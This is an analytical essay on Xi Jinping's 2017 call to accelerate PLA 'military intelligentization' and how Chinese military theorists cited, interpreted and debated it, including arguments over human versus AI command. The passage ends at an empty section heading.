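# Xi Jinping's 2017 call to accelerate military intelligentization and its uptake in PLA theory

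## What Xi said in October 2017 and what the PLA was already writing

Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is the Chinese term for using artificial intelligence and autonomous systems throughout military affairs, in command and training as well as weapons. On 18 October 2017, Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed it up. The instruction was a nine-character phrase in the middle of a sentence in his report to the Party's 19th National Congress. PLA authors have quoted it many times since, but some were already writing about intelligentization in 2015 and 2016.

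### The Party's army and its theorists

The PLA answers to the Communist Party before it answers to the Chinese state. The Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs (2016), a research unit at the US National Defense University, described it as "a Leninist military" with a duty to defend Party rule. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA, is a Party organ chaired by Xi. Fravel (2015) explains in *China's New Military Strategy* that the CMC's guidance is authoritative for all the PLA's combat-related activities.

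By 2017 Xi had reorganized much of the command structure below the CMC. He had abolished the PLA's four general departments and replaced its seven military regions with five theater commands, which Saunders and Wuthnow (2016) list as the main changes in *China's Goldwater-Nichols?*. The 2017 congress then wrote the "CMC chairman responsibility system" into the Party's constitution. In the commentary *中国共産党第19回全国代表大会の基礎的分析* (山口, 2017), Yamaguchi Shinji of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies took this as a plain statement that Xi makes the final decisions in the CMC. Earlier leaders had often left the daily running of the PLA to the CMC's uniformed vice-chairmen.

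A Party congress meets every five years, and the general secretary opens it with a long report on subjects ranging from farmland to Hong Kong. He delivers it on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses. Officials treat the report's phrasing as settled policy and reuse it until the next congress revises it (the 2022 report discussed intelligentization again in different words). A phrase in the military section therefore carries the authority of both the Party and the chairman of the CMC when it reaches the PLA.

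The Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading institute for military theory, does much of the work of turning such phrases into doctrine. The PLA reorganized it in 2017. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, the academy directly supports the CMC and is responsible for formulating strategy and doctrine. It also publishes the journal *China Military Science* (中国军事科学), where several of the early texts on intelligentization appeared.

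PLA writers usually divide the modernization of their forces into three stages. Mechanization equips an army with machines such as tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization links those machines and their crews through information networks. According to the summary in 飯田 (2020), *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, the academy's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* based its theory of these two stages on matter, energy and information as the three elements of war. In this theory, mechanized war relied on matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. The Gulf War of 1991 led the PLA to begin full-scale research on joint operations that presupposed informatization, according to Sugiura (2022), *The PLA's Pursuit of Enhanced Joint Operations Capabilities*. Intelligentization is the third stage, in which AI takes over or assists with work that people in a networked force still do themselves,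 such as sorting sensor data or weighing courses of action.

### The clause and its translation

The directive in Chinese is 加快军事智能化发展. The official English version, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published alongside the Chinese, is "speed up development of intelligent military". A more literal translation would be "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". 智能 means "intelligence" or "intelligent", as in the Chinese for artificial intelligence, and the suffix 化 works like "-ize" or "-ization". 智能化 therefore describes a process, while "intelligent military" suggests a finished thing.

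Kania considers "smart", which would be a more natural translation, but settles on "intelligentization" because *China Military Science* had used that word in its own English and because it keeps the parallel with informatization (信息化) visible. In Chinese, mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (机械化, 信息化, 智能化) all end in the same suffix and read as a series. The official English of the 2017 report translates them as "mechanization", "IT application" and "intelligent military", which hides the connection from anyone reading only the English. But "intelligentization" is ungainly and makes the Chinese word look more technical than it is. 智能化 is also an ordinary adjective for any device with some AI in it, such as a drone, so a PLA text that uses the word may not be about a stage of military history.

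Xi's call to speed up intelligentization was one item in a sentence about readiness for war. He had just told the PLA that "a military is built to fight" and that combat capability was the standard for all its work. He then told it to prepare for conflict in every strategic direction, and in both traditional and new security domains; develop new types of combat and support forces; train under realistic conditions; make more use of military strength; speed up intelligentization; and improve its capacity for joint operations "based on the network information system", meaning the networks that connect sensors, command posts and weapons across the services. The stated purpose was to shape the strategic situation, manage crises, and deter and win wars.

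Here intelligentization is a means of fighting better, mentioned in the same sentence as joint operations and new kinds of forces. Xi did not explain how it related to either. The military section never uses the Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能), and it does not define the directive or set a deadline or budget for it. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社) issued a summary the same day, *决胜全面建成小康社会 夺取新时代中国特色社会主义伟大胜利* (2017), which kept the clause word for word. This is only weak evidence of emphasis because the summary kept nearly all of the military section.

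Elsewhere in the same section, Xi set deadlines for the PLA. By 2020 it was to basically achieve mechanization, make major progress in informatization and greatly improve its "strategic capabilities". By 2035 it was to basically complete its modernization, and by the middle of the century it was to become a "world-class" force. None of these goals mentions intelligentization. The deadline for mechanization, the first of the three stages, was still more than two years away when Xi called for faster progress on the third, so he almost certainly did not mean for the PLA to finish one stage before starting another.

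Other parts of the speech were vague too. 山口, who finished his commentary twelve days later, observed that Xi had said almost nothing about the content of the goals for 2035 and mid-century. He also found it unclear what "world-class" meant, although parity with the US military was a reasonable guess. He had to give his own interpretation of the directive, which he took as a call to integrate informatization and AI further and build a system of operations covering the whole force in real time. He connected this with 5G communications and the spread of networked devices, and he counted AI, robotics and laser weapons among the "new types of combat forces" that Xi wanted. This reading is sensible, but it relies heavily on networks. Someone could fairly object that it describes better informatization more than a new stage, and nothing in the report settles which it is.

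As the same commentary points out, the closing words about crises and war had already appeared in the 2015 defence white paper. The white paper had also used the term 智能化 (intelligentization).

### Intelligentization before the speech

That white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Military Strategy* (2015), listed "long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned weapons" as a growing feature of a worldwide revolution in military affairs. "Smart" here translates 智能化. *Highlights from China's New Defense White Paper, "China's Military Strategy"* (Campbell, 2015) ranks such white papers as China's most authoritative statements on national security and notes that the CMC approves them, although Beijing also uses them for public relations abroad. But the white paper used "smart" to describe weapons, foreign ones at least as much as Chinese ones. It described the form of war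 as a whole as changing towards "informationization", and it told the PLA to prepare for "informationized local wars". Official policy in May 2015 therefore had no doctrine of intelligentized war.

In the second 2015 issue of *China Military Science*, Major General Wang Kebin, who directed the informatization department of the PLA's old General Staff, divided China's "information revolution" into three steps: digitalization, networkization and now intelligentization. Kania's essay *数字化*, written for The Strategy Bridge four months before the congress, takes its title from Wang's scheme. Wang placed intelligentization inside the information revolution, as its last step, whereas the standard three-stage list puts it after informatization. Kania describes it both ways, as "a new stage in China's informatization revolution" in one place and as a stage beyond informatization in another. Writing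 from before the 2017 directive already contained the same ambiguity as the directive.

On 28 January 2016 *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the army's official newspaper, published Pang Hongliang's essay "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". The Strategy Bridge cites it as a sign of how closely PLA authors were studying the Third Offset, a US Defense Department strategy meant to keep the American lead over rivals through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The influence is plausible, because PLA writers feared falling a generation behind the United States, as they had once done with information technology, and they freely borrowed American vocabulary. For example, they adopted the distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who only supervises.

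Two months later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The editors of *China Military Science* held a workshop on the match and on the intelligentization of military command and decision-making, and published a summary by 2 April. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) describes the result as a turning point for PLA strategists, because it seemed to show a machine doing the sort of complex planning that commanders do. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a general. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that same month of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would move too fast for human minds to follow.

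It is harder to say how much the match mattered. AlphaGo's victory was thin evidence about war, because Go players see the whole board and agree on the rules, and commanders have neither advantage. The idea cannot have begun with the match either, since Wang and Pang had both published before it. The match probably gave a specialist topic a wider audience and turned attention towards command, whereas the white paper had dealt only with weapons. Kania's claim that it caught the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels" rests on seminars and articles, which are good evidence of what theorists found exciting but much weaker evidence about the CMC.

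The clearest sign of interest near the top is an article of 15 August 2016 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, by the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which plans operations and drafts military strategy. Kania reports that the department wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support, and called for building AI, big data and cloud computing into the PLA's new joint operations command system.

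The article's subtitle presents it as a study of what Xi had said on a visit to the CMC's joint operations command centre on 20 April. In Xinhua's account of the visit, *采取超常措施培养联合作战指挥人才* (李 and 黎, 2016), Xi asked for better command arrangements and extraordinary measures to train joint commanders. According to 郭 (2016) in the *Global Times*, he also urged officers to study how *informatized* wars are won. Xi may have spoken about AI without the press reporting it, but on the published record the department's staff seem to have added AI themselves to a study of a speech about something else. The article matters for tracing the effect of the 2017 directive through later citations, because it shows PLA authors presenting AI proposals as the study of Xi's words fourteen months before he told them to accelerate intelligentization.

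Technical work was also under way. Researchers at the PLA's National Defence University submitted *军用信息系统智能化的挑战与趋势* (郭, 贺 and colleagues, 2016) in June 2016. The paper dealt with making military information systems intelligent, and covered deep learning, threat evaluation and battlefield situation assessment. The National Natural Science Foundation of China helped fund it. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, a major general and the chief engineer of China's wargaming programme, lectured on the same problem that July.

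In March 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the head of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, told *PLA Daily* that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that AI would change how units organize, equip themselves and fight. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Most of the plan is civilian, but its list of uses includes national defence, specifically support for command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction" (军事推演), a term that covers wargaming, simulation and planning. It also called for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between companies, universities and the armed forces. The government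 therefore had a dated target for AI three months before the congress, where the Party gave the army its instruction without a target date.

Kania, who had spoken with PLA academics, found no coherent or agreed theory of AI in warfare among them in late 2017, and no formal PLA strategy for it. Some writers expected machines to do most of the fighting, while others cautioned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the army should apply it where there was a definite need.

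The directive cannot have started this debate. The debate may have helped put the directive into the report, since senior officers such as Liu were making the case in public that spring, but the dates alone cannot prove it. Xi added authority and urgency. Wang and Pang had written as individual authors, the Joint Staff Department spoke for one part of the CMC's staff, and the State Council does not command the PLA. The white paper had the CMC's approval but used 智能化 only to describe a trend in weapons. In October 2017 Xi, who led the Party and chaired the CMC, applied the word to military affairs as a whole and gave an order to speed up (加快) intelligentization.

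## How Academy of Military Science and other PLA authors tied their work to the directive

Xi's order left the PLA's theorists to work out what the PLA should do differently. They usually follow guidance from above. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes three levels. At the top is the Party's "military guiding theory" (党的军事指导理论), which collects the ideas of Marx and of China's leaders from Mao to Xi. Below it are the CMC's strategic guidelines, which set out the kind of war the PLA should prepare for. At the third level, the CMC and the AMS develop operational concepts and doctrine, the ways of fighting that commanders teach and rehearse. When the Party updates its guiding theory, the two lower levels have to change to match.

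The PLA has been slow to turn its leaders' guidance into doctrine. PLA leaders agreed on basic guidance for joint operations after conferences in 1996 and 1997, but the CMC issued its first real joint doctrine only after a committee had spent four years on it. The PLA never formally issued the manual it wrote to go with Hu Jintao's 2004 guideline. It was still drafting the manual for Xi's 2015 guideline, on winning "informatized local wars", when Burke and colleagues published their study.

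The 2017 directive was at the top of this chain. According to 山口, the same congress report made Xi's "thought" on a strong military the guide for building the armed forces. "Thought" is an important term in Party usage, and Mao and Deng Xiaoping each had a body of military thought named after them. One of the four pillars of Xi's thought is strengthening the military through science and technology, so the theorists could easily fit AI into it.

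The CMC did not issue a new guideline to match Xi's call. Seven years later, Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, still wrote that the PLA might switch from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. PLA authors in late 2017 therefore had a phrase from the top level but no intermediate guidance on how to apply it. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army, suggests that "winning informatized local wars" no longer described PLA thinking and that a slogan about AI-enhanced battles would fit better. That may well be true of the theorists, but he bases it mostly on newspaper essays, whose writers had far more freedom than the people who draft guidelines.

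PLA writers also hold that military theory must absorb new scientific findings as well as Party ideology. A theorist who expected machine learning to change command therefore had a professional reason to write about it even if Xi had never mentioned it. This makes later citations of the directive hard to interpret, because it may have set the research agenda, or authors may have added an approved phrase to work already under way. A rough test is how much of a text's argument remains when the references to Xi are removed.

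Some PLA articles depend entirely on the official guidance they discuss. In the first 2017 issue of *China Military Science*, Luo Derong, a senior colonel at the PLA's Nanjing Political Science Academy, explained the 2015 guideline. Luo described three of its characteristics and drew seven themes from one of them, at times in words that Thomas found almost identical to the white paper's.

### A rebuilt academy and a reason to cite Xi

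The academy's 2017 reorganization brought theorists and defence technologists into one institution. *PLA Daily* was discussing the new research system in August, two months before the congress. By January 2018 the academy had selected more than 120 researchers from across the armed forces to fill urgent gaps. Xi visited in May 2018 and, according to Xinhua's headline, called for a high-level research institution to support the Party's goal of a strong military, wording broad enough to cover nearly any project.

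In a 2019 *PLA Daily* feature, military researchers described combining theory and technology. Yao Jian, who had trained as an engineer, wanted colleagues to develop operational concepts alongside experiments that could test them. Yao expected technology to advance theory and theory to guide technical research. Wu Yongliang, who had come to research from a frontline unit, thought that a first-rate army designs its wars while lesser armies react to them. People with this outlook would probably have taken up AI without a directive. The academy's reform is a rival explanation to the directive. If the academy produced more work on intelligentization after 2017, one reason may be that it now employed more people who could do it.

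They also had good reason to mention Xi. Under the chairman responsibility system, every officer's career depends on a hierarchy that he heads. Quoting him takes little effort, and leaving him out could look like a slight. The habit of citing the leader predates the 2017 amendment to the Party constitution. Thomas counted 42 articles on Hu Jintao's military ideas in *China Military Science* during Hu's years in power. Such citations are therefore poor evidence of a leader's influence, since authors would have included them whether or not he had influenced their work.

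### The first ten weeks

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi was among the first to respond. On 22 October 2017, four days after Xi's speech, the state broadcaster carried Liu's remarks under a headline calling the development of military intelligentization a "strategic opportunity" for the PLA to overtake. The Chinese headline contains seven of the directive's nine characters, 军事智能化发展, omitting only "accelerate".

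Liu drew from the phrase the task of "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车), though Xi's clause does not mention overtaking anyone. The metaphor comes from motor racing, where a driver who is behind on the straight can pass on the inside when the road turns. Applied to armies, it means that a change in technology gives the weaker side a chance to pass the leader, which it would not get by copying the leader's existing weapons. Liu's argument depends on AI being such a change, a point he had stressed before the congress. Kania quoted him that June as seeing the world "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution".

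Liu worked for the CMC, so his interview is evidence about the high command's technology officials more than about the academy. His argument would be almost the same without the references to Xi. He already held this view of AI in March, so the directive did not give him the idea, but it did give him backing. By late October he could present the view as a way of carrying out the Party's instructions.

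Zhang Fengpo's essay "Military Intelligence Should Give Prominence to the Human Role" (军事智能要突出人的作用) appeared on the Party's news website on 29 November. 謝游麟 (2020), writing in a Taiwanese air force journal, cites it without giving Zhang an institution, so it may not be an academy text. Its title addresses the role of people once machines can do more, which Xi's directive to accelerate did not mention. The idea that people matter more than weapons goes back to Mao, and a PLA author could have applied it to AI in any year, but the timing suggests that the congress made the subject topical. Still, Zhang's theme looks more like a condition on the directive than something derived from it.

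Chen Dongheng, apparently a researcher at the academy, came closest to the directive's wording. On 27 December, ten weeks after the speech, he published "Exert Great Effort to Promote Military Intelligentization" in *Study Times*, the weekly newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. The title repeats the directive but replaces "accelerate" with "exert great effort to promote".

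The choice of newspaper helps to explain this, because officials all over China spend the months after a congress studying its report, and a Party School weekly is a natural place to explain a line of it. In July 2015, six weeks after the white paper on military strategy, *Study Times* ran a similar commentary by Wen Bing on what the document meant for war preparations. According to Thomas, Wen was already describing an advanced form of informatized war that included "smart manipulation". Chen's article thus belongs to an established genre in which an author explains a new official text to officials. The directive sets the topic but need not supply the explanation. Wen's essay shows this, because the white paper had no such formula for informatized war.

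### Essays in *PLA Daily*

Much more material is available from 2018 onward. Thomas summarizes about twenty essays on AI and future war that *PLA Daily* published between March 2018 and early 2020. Going by his summaries, the essays argue from what the technology can do, foreign practice and what a commander would need, and none bases its argument on the directive.

In March 2018, Wang Yonghua described a chain for generating combat power in which units share a picture of the battlefield, synchronize their actions and then concentrate their force. He added that the machine's thinking must always remain under human control. That September, Zuo Dengyun and two colleagues attributed the move from informatized to intelligentized operations to big data, cloud computing and neural networks. Neither argument depends on Xi's directive. Both papers may still have cited it, because Thomas was summarizing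 them for American military planners and would have had little reason to record a courtesy reference to Xi. His summaries are good evidence of what the arguments depended on, but they don't reliably show how often PLA writers cited the directive.

These essays also should not be treated as the academy's position. Thomas seldom gives the writers' institutions, and the known affiliations are often outside the academy. Huang Peirong, one of Zuo's co-authors, was a professor at the Naval Command Academy. The academy had other ways to state its views as an institution. In 2004 and 2005, *China Military Science* carried long articles on strategic deterrence and war control signed only by an AMS research group, whereas the *PLA Daily* essays are signed by individuals.

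These writers also argued with one another. On 26 March 2019, Gu Jingchao and Liu Kui urged caution about letting AI make command decisions, because an enemy who worked out an algorithm's logic could trick it. Three weeks later, Yuan Yi and two co-authors published an essay whose title began "Also Discuss", a standard way of answering an earlier piece. They argued that most tactical command authority was already passing to AI, but that strategic authority had to stay with people. Yuan's subject came from Gu and Liu at least as much as from Xi. As writers in a debate respond to each other, the original directive explains less and less of what they write.

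By the start of the 2020s, some authors were using intelligentization as a settled term. A 2020 essay in *PLA Daily* opens with the demands of intelligentized joint operations and goes straight to data, computing power and algorithms. It contrasts informatized war, with a human in the loop, with a future kind of war that has "data in the loop". A 2021 *PLA Daily* essay on precision strikes mentions the directive's phrase "military intelligentization" in passing, as a trend that will improve reconnaissance, command and firepower as it advances. If Xi's wording helped make the term this ordinary, its influence would be wide but very hard to trace, because authors don't need to cite anyone for a common word.

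### Titles in *China Military Science*, 2013–2018

A journal's tables of contents are better evidence of whether the field as a whole changed direction than essays chosen for their interest in AI. Thomas lists titles from *China Military Science* for 2013 to 2018, including a separate list of articles connected with Xi. His lists cover only seven bimonthly issues after the speech, because the first that clearly follows it is No. 6 of 2017 and he had none from 2019 or 2020.

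Articles linked to Xi became more common, but the increase began before the congress. Thomas's list has 29 in the 21 issues from the start of 2014 to No. 3 of 2017, or about 1.4 an issue. Nos. 4 and 5 of 2017 have 11 between them, most of them on "strengthening the military", and the seven issues after the speech have 24, or 3.4 an issue. The PLA's 90th anniversary was also in 2017.

None of the 24 later titles mentions AI or intelligentization. The clearest example is the first issue of 2018, which has eight articles tied to Xi, on subjects including weapons, joint operations, science and technology, training, and governing the forces by law. Xi had mentioned joint operations in the same sentence of his report as intelligentization, and they got their own article. Thomas shortened the titles in this list, so he may have cut an occasional reference to AI, but he is unlikely to have cut an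 article's main subject. Authors could evidently show that they were studying Xi by writing on many other topics.

For comparison, Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in March 2015. Thomas translates it as "civil-military integration" and lists every title on it. The seven issues before No. 3 of 2015 had one such title, and the seven issues starting with No. 3 had nine, including one that begins "Implement the National Strategy". When a leader sets a theory journal's agenda by raising a subject, titles on it should increase roughly like this within a year.

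Thomas's lists show no such surge for intelligentization, although his coverage of AI is patchier. He lists most of the AI items by topic, without dates. Five are plainly about AI or autonomy: the challenges of a "new intelligence era", algorithm war, using AI to dispel the fog of war, autonomous weapons, and AI and the law of armed conflict. Only the last has a date, apparently No. 2 of 2018. Even if all five came out after the speech, they would be fewer than the nine on civil-military integration. Adding three items on drones and four on big data would bring the total to twelve, but these were established subjects that did not need Xi's encouragement. The articles on the game of Go cannot be assumed to be about AI, since one of them came out in late 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and concerned strategy between human opponents.

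Seven issues are enough to rule out a sudden rush of articles about the directive in this journal, but not a slower effect. Luo's commentary on the 2015 guideline appeared more than a year and a half after the white paper, and a research project that began in early 2018 might have produced its first article in 2019 or 2020, just when Thomas's lists stop. Titles are also an incomplete guide to content. An article with a title about algorithm war could quote Xi throughout, and one with a title about Xi's view of joint operations could be mostly about AI.

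### The role of editors

There is a stronger case that editors set the agenda than that authors did. On 8 November 2018, four of the essays that Thomas summarizes appeared on a single page of *PLA Daily*. Four sets of authors are unlikely to have submitted such similar pieces for the same day by chance, so an editor probably planned the page. That editor may have had the directive in mind, or may just have liked the subject. Xu Sanfei helped edit the newspaper's military forum page for both the 2020 essay on joint operations and the 2021 essay on precision strikes. The tastes of a few people like Xu could explain much of what outsiders read as a trend in PLA thought.

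A later article, Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has an explicit link to Xi. It was written for a series in *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's newspaper. According to the translator's note, the newspaper ran the series to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare and what Xi meant when he called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" in his 2022 congress report. Xi's phrase therefore led to new articles, though Zhang still had to judge what AI could and could not do from the technology itself.

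## What PLA theorists took intelligentization to mean

Writers like Zhang had a lot of freedom to interpret intelligentization because the PLA had not defined it. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found neither an official definition nor a formal plan. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, still found no official guidance on how the PLA would fight an intelligentized war, and called the definitions "purposefully vague". The vagueness may not have been deliberate, though, since disagreement among theorists would have produced the same result.

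### A new kind of war, or a better version of the old one

Some theorists offered their own definitions. In 2018 Li Shijiang and two co-authors at the PLA's National Defence University defined intelligentized warfare as a form of war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods" (quoted in Iida, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*). In November 2019 Huang Heqing, Xu Jinhua and Yuan Yi wrote of using AI throughout the armed forces to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, cite this as one of the few explicit definitions they found. The idea of enhancing or extending human intelligence drew little objection in the PLA, but theorists argued for years over replacing it.

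Other definitions were closer to slogans, too vague for a staff officer to plan an operation from. In March 2018 Xinhua explained "intelligent operations" through six phrases, including "brain-machine fusion" and "unmanned struggle for mastery", as translated in China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?*.

Theorists also disagreed about whether intelligentized war was a new kind of war, an ambiguity that goes back at least to Wang Kebin's three steps of 2015. Li Minghai of the National Defence University argued that it was, because the way a society produces things determines how it fights. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and information societies with networks. He expected war to change again once AI took over calculation from the human brain. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, saw AI as a continuation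 of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering accepted both views, since AI is a kind of information technology but might still prove revolutionary.

Iida traces the disagreement to different forecasts. Writers who expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon saw a break with the past, while those who expected it to remain an assistant saw continuity. This explanation is persuasive, and it means that studying Xi's clause could not have settled the question.

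Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi argued in *PLA Daily* on 20 June 2019 that a new form of war exists once the technology of the main weapons, the organization of forces, and the way commanders use them have changed in kind, one after another. By this standard, buying thousands of AI-guided drones would not be enough on its own. The three writers judged that war was still moving towards the advanced stage of informatization, with intelligent features becoming more obvious.

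The National Defence University was bolder in its 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. (Some accounts wrongly credit this edition to the Academy of Military Science, which produced the 2013 one.) *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) argues that the book makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marks a "decisive doctrinal turn". "Doctrinal" is probably too strong, because a university can teach officers a concept that the CMC has not adopted.

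### The CNA survey

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study for CNA, an American research organization, is the broadest survey of the early writing. They searched Chinese media from 18 October 2017 to 1 December 2020 for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", found 52 articles in six outlets, and coded them by theme. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 percent of the articles, *Study Times* 9 percent, *China Social Science News* 8 percent, *China National Defense News* 6 percent, and *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily* 4 percent each. Authors affiliated with the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter of the articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the writers often pass quickly over technical problems, since none of the outlets is a research journal.

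The paper's sample starts on the day of Xi's speech because it was meant to show the discussion that followed. It contains nothing earlier for comparison, so it can't measure the speech's effect. One of the search terms was Xi's own phrase, so the search favoured writers who had picup his vocabulary and could miss people making the same arguments in other words. Some of the ideas predated the speech. The paper's source for the claim that influencing an enemy's mind can win a war without fighting is a *PLA Daily* article by Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng from 17 October 2017, the day before Xi spoke.

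Thirty-one of the 52 articles discuss data, algorithms or computing power. Writers called data the "new oil", and in autumn 2019 academy researchers ran a weekly series in *PLA Daily* on military big data. They wanted the PLA to standardize and centralize its databases and use common formats. This was sensible advice, but it would have applied equally to an informatized army. Several writers expected war to become a contest of algorithms, in which the side with better ones would predict events sooner. Li Minghai called this the "algorithm game" and imagined a "cloud brain" connecting every unit, but as China Brief pointed out, he gave no concrete steps for building it. Some writers hoped quantum, optical and biological computers would provide the computing power.

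PLA theorists expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting, often in swarms of cheap drones that would exhaust an enemy's expensive defences. They also emphasized the "cognitive domain", meaning what enemy commanders, soldiers and civilians perceive and believe. An attacker could influence it by faking images, corrupting data or tampering with command software. Some of this writing was fanciful. One author cited unnamed media reports that Russia had a "zombie gun" for controlling people's thoughts. Another described a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria as a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", although the Russian troops had used electronic warfare to take over six of the thirteen drones, not to influence people.

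Several writers thought AI would favour whoever struck first, because it speeds up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"), and because autonomous weapons can lie in wait near their targets. Some added that cheap robots would make war more likely by lowering its cost. Others expected AI weapons to become so destructive that states would restrain themselves, as they have with nuclear weapons.

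At least one Chinese essay discussed how first strikes might escalate a conflict, although Pollpeter and Kerrigan found none. It appeared on 7 May 2020 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper that supplied most of their sample, and warned that AI would leave an opponent less time to respond, greatly increase the temptation to pre-empt and put strategic stability at risk. It also described an AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no great power dares to fall behind even though the systems are unreliable. The essay uses the phrase "the application of AI in war", so their search terms may have missed it.

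Eleven of the 52 articles raise ethical problems. Writers worried that machines would fail to tell civilians from soldiers, that operators would grow numb to killing, and that nobody would be clearly responsible for mistakes. Chen Cong, a legal writer, suggested in January 2018 that responsibility should depend on the human role. The developer would answer for a system that acts without people, the human operators for their own errors when they share decisions with a machine, and the commander when AI only supplies information. Yuan Yi wanted one major power to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. China took a much narrower official position, telling a UN expert group in 2018 that it was interested in banning only lethal weapons that operate with no human control.

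### Chen and Dong's dialectical argument

On 15 May 2019, *PLA Daily* published "Military Intelligentization in the Dialectical Perspective" (辩证视域下的军事智能化) by Chen Dongheng and Dong Junlin. Chen's December 2017 article in *Study Times* had repeated most of Xi's phrase in its title. In the Marxism that PLA officers study, dialectics means understanding a thing through the opposites it contains, such as strength and weakness or people and weapons, and through how each side shapes and limits the other.

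The points that Pollpeter and Kerrigan take from the essay fit this method well. Chen and Dong were among those who saw algorithms as the core of AI. But an army needs electricity, information networks and command centres to run its algorithms. An enemy could weaken the whole system by damaging any of these with explosives, cyberattacks or electronic warfare, including electromagnetic pulse weapons. An army that hands more of its fighting to AI therefore becomes both stronger and more exposed, and it would be a mistake to speed up intelligentization without protecting the systems it depends on. Chen and Dong also considered existing international rules inadequate and wanted new standards for military AI.

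No step in this argument relies on Xi's directive. The argument is rather general, however, because an informatized army also stops working when the power fails. Writing in *PLA Daily* in February 2020, Luo Fengqi described a weakness more specific to AI. Systems trained by deep learning are hard to interpret, and an enemy can mislead them with corrupted data or disguises.

Chen also argued in March 2020 that cheap robotic systems would make war more likely. That October, in an article on the safety of military AI, Chen and Li Xinan warned that long exposure to virtual battlefields could distort soldiers' morality.

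### Who should command

Working with machines was one of the most common themes in the CNA sample, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles, and most writers kept people in charge. Many relied on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They also argued on practical grounds that people must still invent, build and manage the machines, and that commanders can deceive, improvise and take risks in ways that machines cannot copy. They saw war as a conflict between people, so winning means changing what people are willing to do. Ma Rongsheng also cited political belief and courage, which had let weaker armies beat stronger ones. This matches the PLA's understanding of its own history, in which flexible tactics made up for poor equipment.

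Some of these reasons are better than others. Designing a weapon does not put an engineer in command of it. The political nature of war is a good reason for people to set its aims, but it leaves open who should pick targets. The argument from creativity gets weaker as machines improve. In the same June 2019 issue of *PLA Daily*, Yang Yaohui already expected AI to offer commanders moves they had not thought of, as AlphaGo had done in Go.

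Marxist texts don't settle the question of human control either, since an officer could quote Mao to support keeping it and Friedrich Engels to support giving it up. A *PLA Daily* essay of 24 October 2026 opens with Engels's observation that new military technology changes the way armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

The minority who expected machines to take over mainly argued that machines would be faster. They reasoned that if AI can complete the OODA loop in milliseconds, a commander who insists on approving each step will lose to one who does not. Li Minghai drew on AlphaGo's victory to predict that neural networks would eventually take people "out of the loop". Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expected advanced AI to coordinate operations, control the pace of battle and make the decisions.

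The two sides overlapped. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite six articles for the minority view, and they also cite four of these, including Li's, for the view that people have qualities machines lack. Li could hold both views because he was describing different times. Iida explains that Li expected people and machines to share decisions first, and neural networks to decide alone only if the technology advanced much further.

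Others divided authority by level of command. Yuan Yi and two co-authors, whose reply to Gu and Liu kept strategic authority with people, wanted AI to have command at the tactical level in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. They thought people should take over when an action is politically sensitive, has a special purpose or happens in complicated surroundings. At the campaign level, AI could do part of the work of planning, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources. People would decide when to start and end combat and would control weapons that could kill on a large scale. But a tactical action may not look politically sensitive until it has gone wrong. If an air-defence system shot down an airliner, for example, the consequences would be strategic.

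### Doubts about whether it would work

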